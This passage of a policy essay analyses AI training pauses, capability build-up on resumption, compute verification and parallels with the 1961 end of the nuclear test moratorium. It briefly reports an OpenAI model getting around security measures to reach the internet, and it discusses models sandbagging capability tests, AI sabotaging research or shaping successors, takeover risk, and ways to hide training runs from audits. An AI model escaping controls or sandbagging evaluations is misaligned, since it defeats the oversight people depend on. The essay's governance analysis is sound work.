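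Moving these people could slow progress more than the late training run does. If they made up 5 percent of Anthropic's research labor, Greenblatt's formula suggests capability research would be about 3 percent slower while they were away. Over a year, that would delay progress by about ten days, compared with 2 to 3 days for the late training run.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can fall behind its competitors for several weeks while the date at which it reaches dangerous capabilities hardly changes. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

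StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted the passage about the delay on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. The gaps between Anthropic's earlier pretraining runs would help settle the question. If the company normally waits two months between runs, this six-week delay may have changed little.

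The next model's capabilities will not clearly show how much of the delay Anthropic recovered. If effective compute normally grows 16-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks. A model built after full recovery would therefore have only about 1.4 times the effective compute of one built after no recovery, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

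Comparing Anthropic's November plans with its January plans would be more useful. If the January run uses more chips, better data or methods researchers found during the delay, the company has stored progress and is releasing it. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has invited could check this. It will also matter whether the 100 employees return to their old work and whether the next pretraining run follows sooner than usual.

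*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier". During that period, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland's estimates of two and four weeks assume that a company keeps such a rule throughout takeoff, so a short experiment would gain much less time. It could still show whether a company can separate capability research from its other uses of a model.

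OpenAI's delays have been less voluntary. In September 2026 it postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. It also canceled a release that month. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it prevents such setbacks. The avoided setbacks would then offset some of the delay from pacing, even without any catch-up afterward.

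### The June withdrawal and the autumn releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted model. *Week of 2026-06-14* (2026) reports that within days users had publicly broken Fable's safeguards and the US government had ordered the company to take models offline on national security grounds. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. It says the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal, and that the models returned on 1 July.

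For 19 days, customers could not use two finished models. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new ones or doing research. It may have freed some chips for research, although the company could also have used them to serve its older models. A nuclear equivalent would be an order to take a new warhead out of service while the laboratories kept testing others. When the models returned, the capability available to the public jumped, but the order had not changed what Anthropic could build.

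By August, frontier AI development seemed "sort of paused", as Siegler (2026) put it in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and OpenAI said it was pausing development of some models while it dealt with possible misalignment. Siegler considered several explanations, including a shortage of compute, the companies' wish to control costs before going public, and their fear of what they were seeing in their newest models.

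Releases then came quickly. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

This looks like the burst of nuclear tests in 1961, but it could have happened in two ways. Companies might have finished models over the summer and waited to release them. Or they might have stopped training, kept finding better methods, and applied them all at once in the autumn. Only the second would be the kind of overhang that matters for a training pause. If it happened, progress inside the companies should have slowed over the summer and then sped up.

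The available measurements show no such slowdown. METR's trend line for OpenAI's pretraining results after February 2026 has no break in the summer, although a gap of a few weeks would be easy to miss with so few models. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in mid-August, which suggests that research continued.

A pause also doesn't easily explain Google's releases. Siegler describes the company as having fallen behind its rivals, not as holding models back, and it had an obvious commercial reason to release models quickly. The autumn burst therefore seems to have come mostly from delayed releases, competition and progress that was already speeding up. OpenAI may also have accumulated some real progress during its pauses, but nobody outside the company has the training dates needed to measure it.

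### Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules limit hardware but leave Chinese researchers free to improve their algorithms, so they provide a long test of whether a shortage of one input speeds up progress in another. In the stored-jump model, the controls lower s and may raise r.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best-known evidence that export controls on chips push companies to develop more efficient methods. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the American controls. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data, which reduced the effect of the slow connections. They also used a mixture-of-experts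 design and lower-precision arithmetic, but these save money for any company, so DeepSeek might have adopted them without the controls.

A rough calculation suggests that the controls have not made Chinese methods much better than American ones. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, that lead is equivalent to having 2.5 to 6.3 times as much effective compute. The 3.5-fold hardware gap between companies falls within this range, so hardware could explain the whole lead if both countries' methods were about equally efficient.

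Chinese companies did not develop all of those methods themselves. They can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted its progress, China would need about a year to catch up. By that estimate, China alone would take about a year to make the progress that American companies make in four to eight months.

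Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several. The more distillation has contributed, the less we can infer from China's progress about how a chip shortage affects research.

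Smuggling makes it unclear how tightly hardware has been restricted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). If Chinese companies have more advanced chips than outside estimates show, their methods have not had to be as efficient to get the same results.

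The controls are still in force, so there is no evidence yet of what happens when such a restriction ends. If a leading Chinese company suddenly had as much compute as its American rival, the 3.5-fold increase would equal about five and a half months of normal progress, enough to close most or all of the gap. But the company would first have to buy, receive and install the chips, while a company coming out of a training pause would already have them installed.

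## Detecting preparations to resume, in 1961 and in AI

A country or company that already has what it needs can resume soon after it decides to, so its rivals get little warning unless they notice it preparing. By 1961 the United States had been monitoring Soviet nuclear tests for twelve years, yet the end of the moratorium surprised Kennedy.

### What the United States watched with

American stations around the Soviet Union recorded sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals, and aircraft collected radioactive debris. Early in 1961 a panel led by the physicist James Fisk reviewed this system for John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, Fisk gave the system a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet explosion of five kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere. It could detect underground explosions above about 5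 to 10 kilotons but could not show that they were nuclear. It could detect almost nothing above an altitude of 30 to 50 kilometers.

The international control system that negotiators were discussing in Geneva would also have detected explosions. The American version had 170 stations, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. It would have taken six years to complete and, with satellites, cost about $2 billion plus $500 million a year. Inspectors would have visited only places where the stations had recorded something suspicious. A country could therefore dig tunnels, lay cable and build new bombs without giving inspectors a reason to come.

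The Fisk panel did consider one way to inspect preparations. To prevent secret tests in space, inspectors could examine every space rocket before launch, perhaps taking it apart to look for nuclear material. The panel saw many obvious political difficulties with this.

Intelligence agencies had to find other preparations through spies, intercepted communications and photographs. In earlier years they had alerted the detection system to roughly where and when Soviet tests would happen. But U-2 spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union after May 1960, which left American analysts with a much poorer view of Soviet test sites for the last 16 months of the moratorium. The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960, but the early pictures could not show objects smaller than about ten meters.

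The panel rated the agencies' ability to detect preparations for a secret test as "poor-to-good". It expected detection to be harder under a ban, because a country that planned to break the ban would try to hide its work. It also thought Soviet officials would not know how much the Americans could detect and would probably overestimate it, which might deter them from cheating.

### The signs before September 1961

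The United States had several hints that the Soviet Union might test. The table shows the number of days from each hint to the first explosion on 1 September.

| Date in 1961 | Sign | Days of warning | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| For many months | Work at Soviet test sites | Unknown | Preparation in case the Soviet Union decided to test |
| 28 July | A scientific panel reports suspicious activity | 35 | Secret tests, or work unrelated to nuclear weapons |
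| 8 August | McCloy reports Khrushchev's talk of 100-megaton bombs | 24 | Military pressure on Khrushchev to test |
| 28 August | The Soviet Union warns aircraft away from part of Siberia | 4 | Tests in the atmosphere soon |
| 30 August | The Soviet Union announces that it will test | 2 | Certain resumption |

American intelligence described the work at the test sites, the first sign and the one that should have given the longest warning, in an estimate of 7 September, after testing had resumed. Analysts may have seen the work earlier without being sure of its purpose. Even if they had understood it, preparations that depend on a later decision do not show when or whether that decision will come.

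In the summer of 1961, Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviets could have been testing in secret. The panel did not know whether they had, according to its summary in the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* (1961). It had seen suspicious activity that might be connected with testing but was "equally compatible with other technical activities". The Soviet Union could have tested underground without leaving any evidence for American intelligence to find. A few secret tests of some kilotons each would very likely have escaped detection. Larger ones would have cost more, taken longer and carried a greater risk of discovery.

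Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, wrote on 3 August that his agencies had no important new information. Edward Teller had been saying publicly that the Soviets had tested underground throughout the moratorium. Norris Bradbury and Carson Mark of Los Alamos did not believe it, and Mark thought that tests small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance anyway. In June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether he thought the Soviets were testing. According to Ogle, Rusk answered that this was hard to know and that a negative was always difficult to prove.

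This argument was about whether the Soviets had already cheated. It did little to show whether they were preparing to test openly, which required different evidence. A country preparing an open test series has to hide its work only until the announcement, and it doesn't have to muffle the explosions.

Panofsky presented his findings to the National Security Council on 8 August. According to minutes taken by Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, Panofsky stressed that a country that tries hard enough can always conceal its tests. General Lemnitzer complained that the United States knew too little about what the Soviets were doing. Dulles replied that it knew much more about Soviet weapons than Lemnitzer supposed, and Kennedy asked for a report on the disagreement.

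### Why the hints did not amount to a warning

At the same meeting, McCloy reported that Khrushchev had told him in late July that 100-megaton bombs would be an economical way to use his large rockets. When they discussed chemical explosions, Khrushchev had remarked that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". Khrushchev had already told his scientists on 10 July that he planned to resume testing that fall.

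Kennedy's advisers understood that the Soviets wanted to test. In a briefing, *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, Bundy (1961) passed on the view of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, that the Soviets were impatient to test and hoped the United States would go first and free them to follow. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from early 1961, had expected Moscow to hold back from open tests at first even if the United States resumed.

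These judgments were reasonable, since the Soviet Union would have preferred its rival to take the blame for resuming tests first. But they made it easy to discount Khrushchev's hints. Officials who expect a rival to wait for them to resume will see its preparations as a precaution. American planners were taking the same precaution by planning tests that Kennedy had not approved.

The last signs were much clearer but came very late. Ogle considers the 28 August warning to aircraft an indication that the Soviets were preparing atmospheric tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, American officials learned of the 30 August announcement through intelligence channels before Soviet radio broadcast it at 7 p.m. Washington time. They began drafting a reply before the broadcast, and the White House released it about two hours afterwards. The next day the CIA's *Current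 Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) attributed the decision to Khrushchev's fear that he was losing his chance of Western concessions over Berlin.

### How the Americans hid their own preparations

In his foreword to Ogle's history, John Foster concludes that the Soviets "are capable of secret preparations for elaborate tests", while the United States is "severely self-constrained". The autumn series supports his claim about the Soviets. Their engineers prepared to fire 45 shots in 65 days, and the Americans had only days of clear warning. His claim about the United States is less certain, because American officials also hid some of their work.

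In May 1961 Bradbury suggested that Los Alamos could deepen a few test holes and prepare electronics under the "convenient umbrella" of Plowshare, the program for civilian nuclear explosions, and Vela, the program for detecting nuclear tests. In June James Reeves of the AEC authorized a contractor to start work on Livermore's tunnels in Nevada and charge the work to Vela.

An inspector in Nevada would have seen the tunnels and been given the believable explanation that they were for research on detecting explosions. This was partly true, since the research did require explosions. The inspector would have needed the AEC's internal letters to learn that the tunnels were also for weapons tests. American analysts faced the same problem with the suspicious activity in the Soviet Union, which they had to interpret from much farther away.

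### Kennedy's demand to inspect preparations

In early 1962, before a disarmament conference in Geneva, Kennedy said that any new agreement would need both monitors to detect Soviet tests and an inspection system to guard against preparations for them, Time reported. This addressed what had gone wrong in 1961, but the Soviet Union had already rejected much less, including a proposal for only 12 inspections a year of suspicious tremors. Inspectors looking for preparations would have needed regular access to test sites, and probably to weapons laboratories, even when there had been no tremor.

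The United States was meanwhile preparing its own atmospheric tests and had said so publicly. But Time wrote that Kennedy was in no rush to announce a final decision until the test facilities were ready. An early announcement would have given opponents of testing longer to attack the decision. Even an open society can have a reason to keep its decision quiet until it is ready to act.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not provide for inspections of tests or preparations. The Joint Chiefs had supported it on the condition that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. The inspectors Kennedy wanted would have been looking for that readiness. A ban on preparations protects each side from a surprise, but it also prevents each side from staying ready to resume in case the other finds a way around the ban.

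### What a company would do to prepare for a training run

A company that planned to resume large training runs would need chips in one place, power to run them and fast connections between them. It would also generate and select data, build training environments, write code and try out methods in small runs.

Chips and buildings leave the most evidence. A large data center takes up to two years to build, needs permits and shows up in satellite images. Manufacturers have records of who bought their chips. But a company would also buy chips to serve customers, so a growing stock of them is only weak evidence that it plans to resume training.

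Data, code and plans are better evidence of what a company intends, but they are mostly visible only from inside the company. It can generate training data by running existing models, which uses its machines in the same way as answering customers does. Small experiments need few chips, so they are hard to detect from outside. A finished plan for a training run is as easy to hide as the five untested devices that Los Alamos had on the shelf in May 1961.

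Most proposals for verification start with chips because they are the easiest part to count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power can be measured and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check that others are complying. To check compliance, inspectors have to find out what the declared chips are doing and whether any chips are undeclared.

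### Verified compute disclosure

Larsen and Dean propose a way to check declared chips, which they designed for limits on the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry includes the type of chip, the time used and who started the job. For research, it also includes the code and data. For a running model, it includes which model it was, how much text it processed and whether any of the output would go into training. The log also links each AI agent to the jobs it launched.
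2. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
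4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step to define. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability work and that many cases are borderline. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) deals with a similar problem in counting the compute used to develop a model. It looks for rules that companies can't easily game and that don't discourage them from managing risks. For example, if every safety test counted against a company's compute limit, the company would have a reason to test less.

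The random sample could catch large errors in sorting. Suppose a share q of the compute a company reports as harmless is used for capability research, and readers would recognize such a project from its description. The chance that none appears among 30 sampled projects is (1 − q)^30, which is about 4 percent if q is 10 percent. If q is 2 percent, the chance is about 55 percent for one disclosure but almost zero over a year of disclosures every two weeks. Misleading descriptions would make such projects much easier to miss, so the auditor would have to check the projects themselves.

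Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They worry especially about computing that a company does not log and capability research that it labels as something else. A company could drift into either without anyone deciding to lie, but leaders could also lie, or staff could hide work from them. Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure.

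One proposal is for companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have consequences. A company could first include them in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later in its financial reports. Chief executives and boards would then have a reason to investigate their own companies before signing.

### What a 6 percent error would miss

An auditor could detect a sudden return to full-speed research even with an error of 6 percent. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example went from a 15 percent cap back to its usual 64 percent, the change would be eight times the error. The next disclosure would expose the change unless the company hid it from the auditor.

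Slow cheating would be harder to detect. If the error refers to 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent could really be using 21 percent. By Greenblatt's formula for research speed, software progress with the same labor would then be about 16 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow, which would weaken the slowdown but not end it.

The error matters more if the rule bans large training runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of between 1.2 and 2.4 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimates. For a company with 1.5 million, a 6 percent error is 90,000 chips. If each had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent efficiency, they could carry out about 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than it took to train most of 2026's Claude models. A company could therefore hide a frontier training run within the error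 if it could connect those chips and keep the staff involved quiet.

A single run of that size would stand out in an accurate log, so the company would have to falsify the log or leave the chips out of it. Missing one large job is a different problem from the average error in sorting thousands of small ones. Auditors could therefore check the largest clusters much more closely than the rest.

The same logs record which model did each piece of internal work, so an auditor could also use them to check whether a company had observed a waiting period before using a new model for research.

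### Chip registries and undeclared compute

Disclosure covers only the chips that an auditor knows about, so an agreement between countries would require an up-to-date registry of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how this would work in the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, a deal that Forethought criticizes for building up dry tinder. Both governments would order the few companies that can design or manufacture advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that the other side could audit.

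The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. It calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion with them. The monitoring equipment for the audited data centers would take a year or two to develop, so a pause that began today would start without it.

A hidden project that would need ten years to reach an intelligence explosion could train a dangerous model sooner. Suppose the United States and China together had the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, with nine times as many in the United States as in China. China would have two million, and if it hid 1.5 percent of them, it would have 30,000 hidden chips. These could perform about 10^26 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like most of 2026's Claude releases. They would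 be too few to automate research on a large scale but enough to break a ban on frontier training.

A stricter limit on training would be harder to enforce, because smaller groups of chips could exceed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. On the same assumptions about speed, about 290 H100s could reach the higher threshold in 100 days, and three could reach the lower one. Inspectors might miss a room with 300 chips even if they could easily find a data center with 100,000.

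Scher and colleagues would therefore combine sales records with many other sources. Companies would have to report their chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for unreported chips, partly by checking power use. Inspectors could demand to visit suspicious sites. Smuggling would make the initial count of chips less reliable, because manufacturers' customer records would not show where smuggled chips had gone.

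### Data centers that only run models

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are training a model or running one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes this among the things that a company or country should be able to prove.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines one way for two parties that distrust each other to check how AI servers are used. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic to and from the servers. A secure computer that both sides can inspect then repeats some of the work and checks that the results match what the operator declared. It reports only facts both sides agreed on in advance, so the inspecting country learns whether the rules were followed but does not get the model or customers' data. The design relies on repeated calculation and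 physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

This could show that nobody used a data center for training, but not that a company had stopped preparing to train, because running models can produce training data. The AI Futures Project's rule that chips may serve only outside customers would make it harder for a company to produce that data for itself. Inspectors could use logs like Larsen and Dean's to check how much output a company stores, but they would still have to judge whether the output was meant for training.

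Outside evaluators working inside a company could learn things that logs don't record. With the employee-like access that Anthropic has promised, they could ask what the pretraining team was doing and whether it had scheduled its next run. Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their restrictions on research. An informant at Khrushchev's meeting on 10 July 1961 could have given Washington more than seven weeks' notice, far more than its instruments did. But evaluators see only the companies that admit them, and a company planning to break an agreement could hide its preparations from them.

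### Warning time and breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from its first forbidden step to the restricted capability. If it takes B days, and others find out after D days, their warning time is

W = B − D.

The warning is long enough if W is at least the time needed to respond. The table's 1961 figures start from the Kremlin meeting of 10 July, although the Soviets had started preparing earlier. The AI figures assume a training run of 100 days and disclosures every two weeks.

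| Case | Breakout time | Time until others know | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests in 1961 | 53 days | 49 days | 4 days |
| Large run in an audited data center | About 100 days | 2 weeks or more, including the audit | At most 12 weeks |
| Large run within the error of the audit | About 100 days | Possibly never | Possibly none |
| New data center, then a large run | Up to about 2 years and 3 months | Some months into construction | Probably more than a year |

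Four days was not enough for the United States to respond with atmospheric tests of its own. It tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet test, but it needed almost six months from Kennedy's order to begin atmospheric tests. To start them on the same day as the Soviet Union, it would have had to begin preparing by about mid-March 1961, just before the Geneva talks reopened. The delay did limited harm, because many of the Soviet tests only checked existing weapons.

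In AI, a rival could respond more quickly if it also had chips installed and a run planned. The party that broke the agreement would then have a lead equal to the time its rival took to find out and decide to respond. A one-month lead would normally mean about a 1.3-fold difference in effective compute. In the earlier example, effective compute grows about 1,550-fold in the year after a two-year pause on large runs, so a one-month lead would mean a 1.8-fold difference. Stored progress therefore increases the advantage that late detection gives the party that broke the agreement.

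Some parts of AI development are easier to monitor than nuclear weapons. The most powerful training runs need enormous buildings and chips from a few manufacturers, and companies already keep detailed records of what their machines do. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors who discover it halfway through can still try to stop it.

After the fact, however, a nuclear test is much easier to prove than a training run. An atmospheric explosion spreads debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, so the United States could detect the Soviet tests even though its intelligence agencies had missed the preparations. A training run produces a file and a larger electricity bill, and from outside, a data center that is training a model can look much like one that is serving customers. Other countries might not find out about a secret run until someone used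 the model, and perhaps not even then.

Commercial demand also makes preparations to resume AI development harder to interpret, because a data center with a million chips could be there to serve customers. The Americans could not be sure what they were seeing even at a Soviet test site, which had few innocent uses.

Breakout time would also shrink during a pause if researchers kept improving algorithms. *Introducing Plan A* warns that university-grade hardware might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and that no agreement could then be verified. If algorithms improved as much as in the earlier example of a two-year ban on large runs only, a country's hidden 1.5 percent of chips could do as much by the end as 22 percent could at the start. If the pause also stopped most research compute, the hidden chips would match about 3 percent at the start.

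## Pause designs meant to prevent a jump on resumption

The more capability builds up during a pause, the less time others have to react when someone breaks the pause. Several groups have therefore tried to design slowdowns that limit this buildup or make the stored capability hard to use. Their designs differ in what companies and countries can accumulate, and in what a sudden end would release.

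| Design | What builds up | What a sudden end would release |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit that rises every year | Some unused hardware | Somewhat larger training runs |
| Cap on compute for capability research | Chips that serve customers | Full-speed research on a larger stock of chips |
| Waiting period for new models | Recent models that may not yet do research | Better AI researchers, immediately |
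| Limit on estimated risk | Models and methods that assessors consider unsafe | The most dangerous of them |
| Plan A | Chips, and published methods that nobody may use | Both, in several countries at once |
| Hardware freeze | Very little | A race on the old stock of chips |
| Ban on large training runs and research | Chips that run existing models | Large runs with old methods |

### Training limits that rise

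The mildest design limits the size of training runs and raises the limit on a schedule. Companies keep training models, so they use new methods as they find them, and only part of their new hardware goes unused. If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and the limit doubles every year, the ratio of hardware to the limit grows 1.3-fold a year. Lifting the limit after two years would then allow a jump of about 1.7-fold, compared with 99-fold in the earlier example of a two-year ban on large runs.

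But such a limit also slows AI very little, which is the main reason it builds up little latent capability. It doesn't stop improvements in algorithms and data, which increase effective compute sixfold a year and account for most of its growth. If the limit doubled every year, effective compute would still grow at about 90 percent of its normal rate on a logarithmic scale. If the limit never rose, it would still grow at about 65 percent of that rate.

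A ceiling on capability would close this gap, because better methods would let a company reach the ceiling sooner but not exceed it. Companies would, however, accumulate unused methods. A government would also have to measure capability reliably. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models do badly on purpose in tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on such tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears.

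### Caps that move compute to customers and safety

For the United States alone, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The cap proposed by Larsen and Dean is similar but directly limits the share of compute devoted to making models more capable.

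Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the AI Futures Project would, with some exceptions, make companies publish the code and results of all research done on the share of chips set aside for safety. A company that used those chips for capability research would fund the work alone, and its competitors would benefit too. But companies would keep their best secret methods out of published work, so the safety research might not apply to their most advanced models. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent only if the research helped safety more than capability.

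The group assumes that the safety research would still help capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them. In effect, the company in Larsen and Dean's example would go from using 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research to using 10 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would fall to about 43 percent of the old speed if its labor stayed the same, or to 16 percent if AI agents did all the research on the same limited chips.

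If the cap ended suddenly, the company's researchers would get more than six times as much compute as soon as engineers could reassign the machines. The chips would already be installed and running, and there would be more of them than when the cap began. During the cap, the company could also have stored up training data and found more efficient ways to run its models.

A company could also get around the cap through its customers. It could have an outside firm use its models as an ordinary customer to generate training data, then buy that data. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Larsen and Dean would have companies separately report any customer use that feeds back into training. In their example, such use takes 2 percent of all compute.

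### Waiting periods

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer waiting period than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. Companies could not use a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more time to respond to it. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

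People who doubt that AI will speed up research much would give up little by accepting this rule, because if they are right, old models would do almost as well as new ones.

The capability stored during a waiting period consists of finished models. Effective compute normally grows about eightfold in nine months, so AI researchers could improve by that much on the day a nine-month wait ended. The actual gap would be smaller because the wait itself slows progress. With a 14-day wait, the gap is only about 1.1-fold. When a waiting period ends, a company can benefit just by changing a permission, without first having to train a model as it would after a training pause.

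### Rules based on risk

The AI Futures Project considers all these rules imperfect substitutes for limiting the danger itself. Under its preferred design, independent assessors have the same access as employees at each company. They estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will cause a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum for this chance. To stay below the maximum, a company has to make a safety case, a detailed argument that its plans are safe enough.

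The group illustrates the maximum with a takeoff that would last a year and a half at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the rule could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is about 1 percent per company per month. This is roughly right, since three companies that each run a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months have a combined risk of 42 percent. The group notes that this is a high risk. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours.

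Under this rule, a company could speed up when it had a strong safety case and would have to stop when it caught a model misbehaving. It would also have a reason to choose a safer design even if it needed ten times as much compute. Amodei's outline for legislation likewise includes risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

The rule doesn't limit any particular input, so a great deal of unused capability could build up under it. Methods and models that assessors considered too dangerous would go unused, and a sudden end to the rule would release exactly those. Assessors could count the growing stockpile as a danger in itself, but the AI Futures Project worries that assessments of near-term risk would miss such long-run effects. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and notes that a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.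 A fixed share of compute is much harder to abuse in this way.

The AI Futures Project thinks stored capability matters less if only the United States slows down, because competition from China would soon force it to speed up again. An international halt could last for decades, so chips and methods would have much longer to accumulate.

### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a story about what its authors think governments should do. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit, and temporarily stop training.

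Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies train new models in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment under close guard, until people trust AI enough to give it some control over government around 2040. When a critic described the plan as a pause to figure out what to do, Thomas Larsen, a co-author, objected that it recommends scaling quickly to the level of top experts and only then pausing. The exchange appears in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

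Under the AI Futures Project's plan, compute keeps growing throughout, and most capability gains are meant to come from it. Companies must publish their research, and an international body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. The authors hope that publication will discourage companies from looking for new methods, since competitors would get them for free. But according to a commenter in the discussion that followed the plan's release, one of the authors, Romeo Dean, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

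*AI 2040* argues against too long a halt because agreements will probably fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports *AI 2040*'s own estimate of about a 48 percent chance that its deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

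If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year. The deal would then have an 18 percent chance of failing in its first three years, and nearly two-thirds of the ten-year risk would come later, when more compute had accumulated.

### The dry tinder arithmetic

By the plan's estimate, an intelligence explosion runs about five times faster for each tenfold increase in compute. Forethought's critique applies this estimate to a collapse in 2033 or 2040.

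| Year the deal collapses | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speedup | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100-fold | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000-fold | About 600 | About 14 hours |

Forethought sees a second source of latent capability in the published methods that the Consortium has banned. A country that left the deal could apply them all almost immediately. Several countries and companies would also have enough chips to try, so each would have a reason to go first, for fear that another might reach superintelligence within a week.

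The later figure is very uncertain. The plan's range for compute growth after 2033 implies a speedup by 2040 of between about 240 and about 1,600. The figure depends even more on the assumption that ten times as much compute makes research five times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that factor would be 2.8 if labor stays the same, and ten if AI does all the work and the number of AI workers grows with the number of chips. Five is between the two, but over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the lower factor gives a speedup of about 60 and the higher one gives 10,000.

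A commenter on Forethought's critique objected that more compute can't shorten every step. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. Another commenter thought the slow step would be retraining, because current models learn new skills only when a company trains the next version. Generating ideas a hundred times faster would therefore not make the whole process a hundred times faster.

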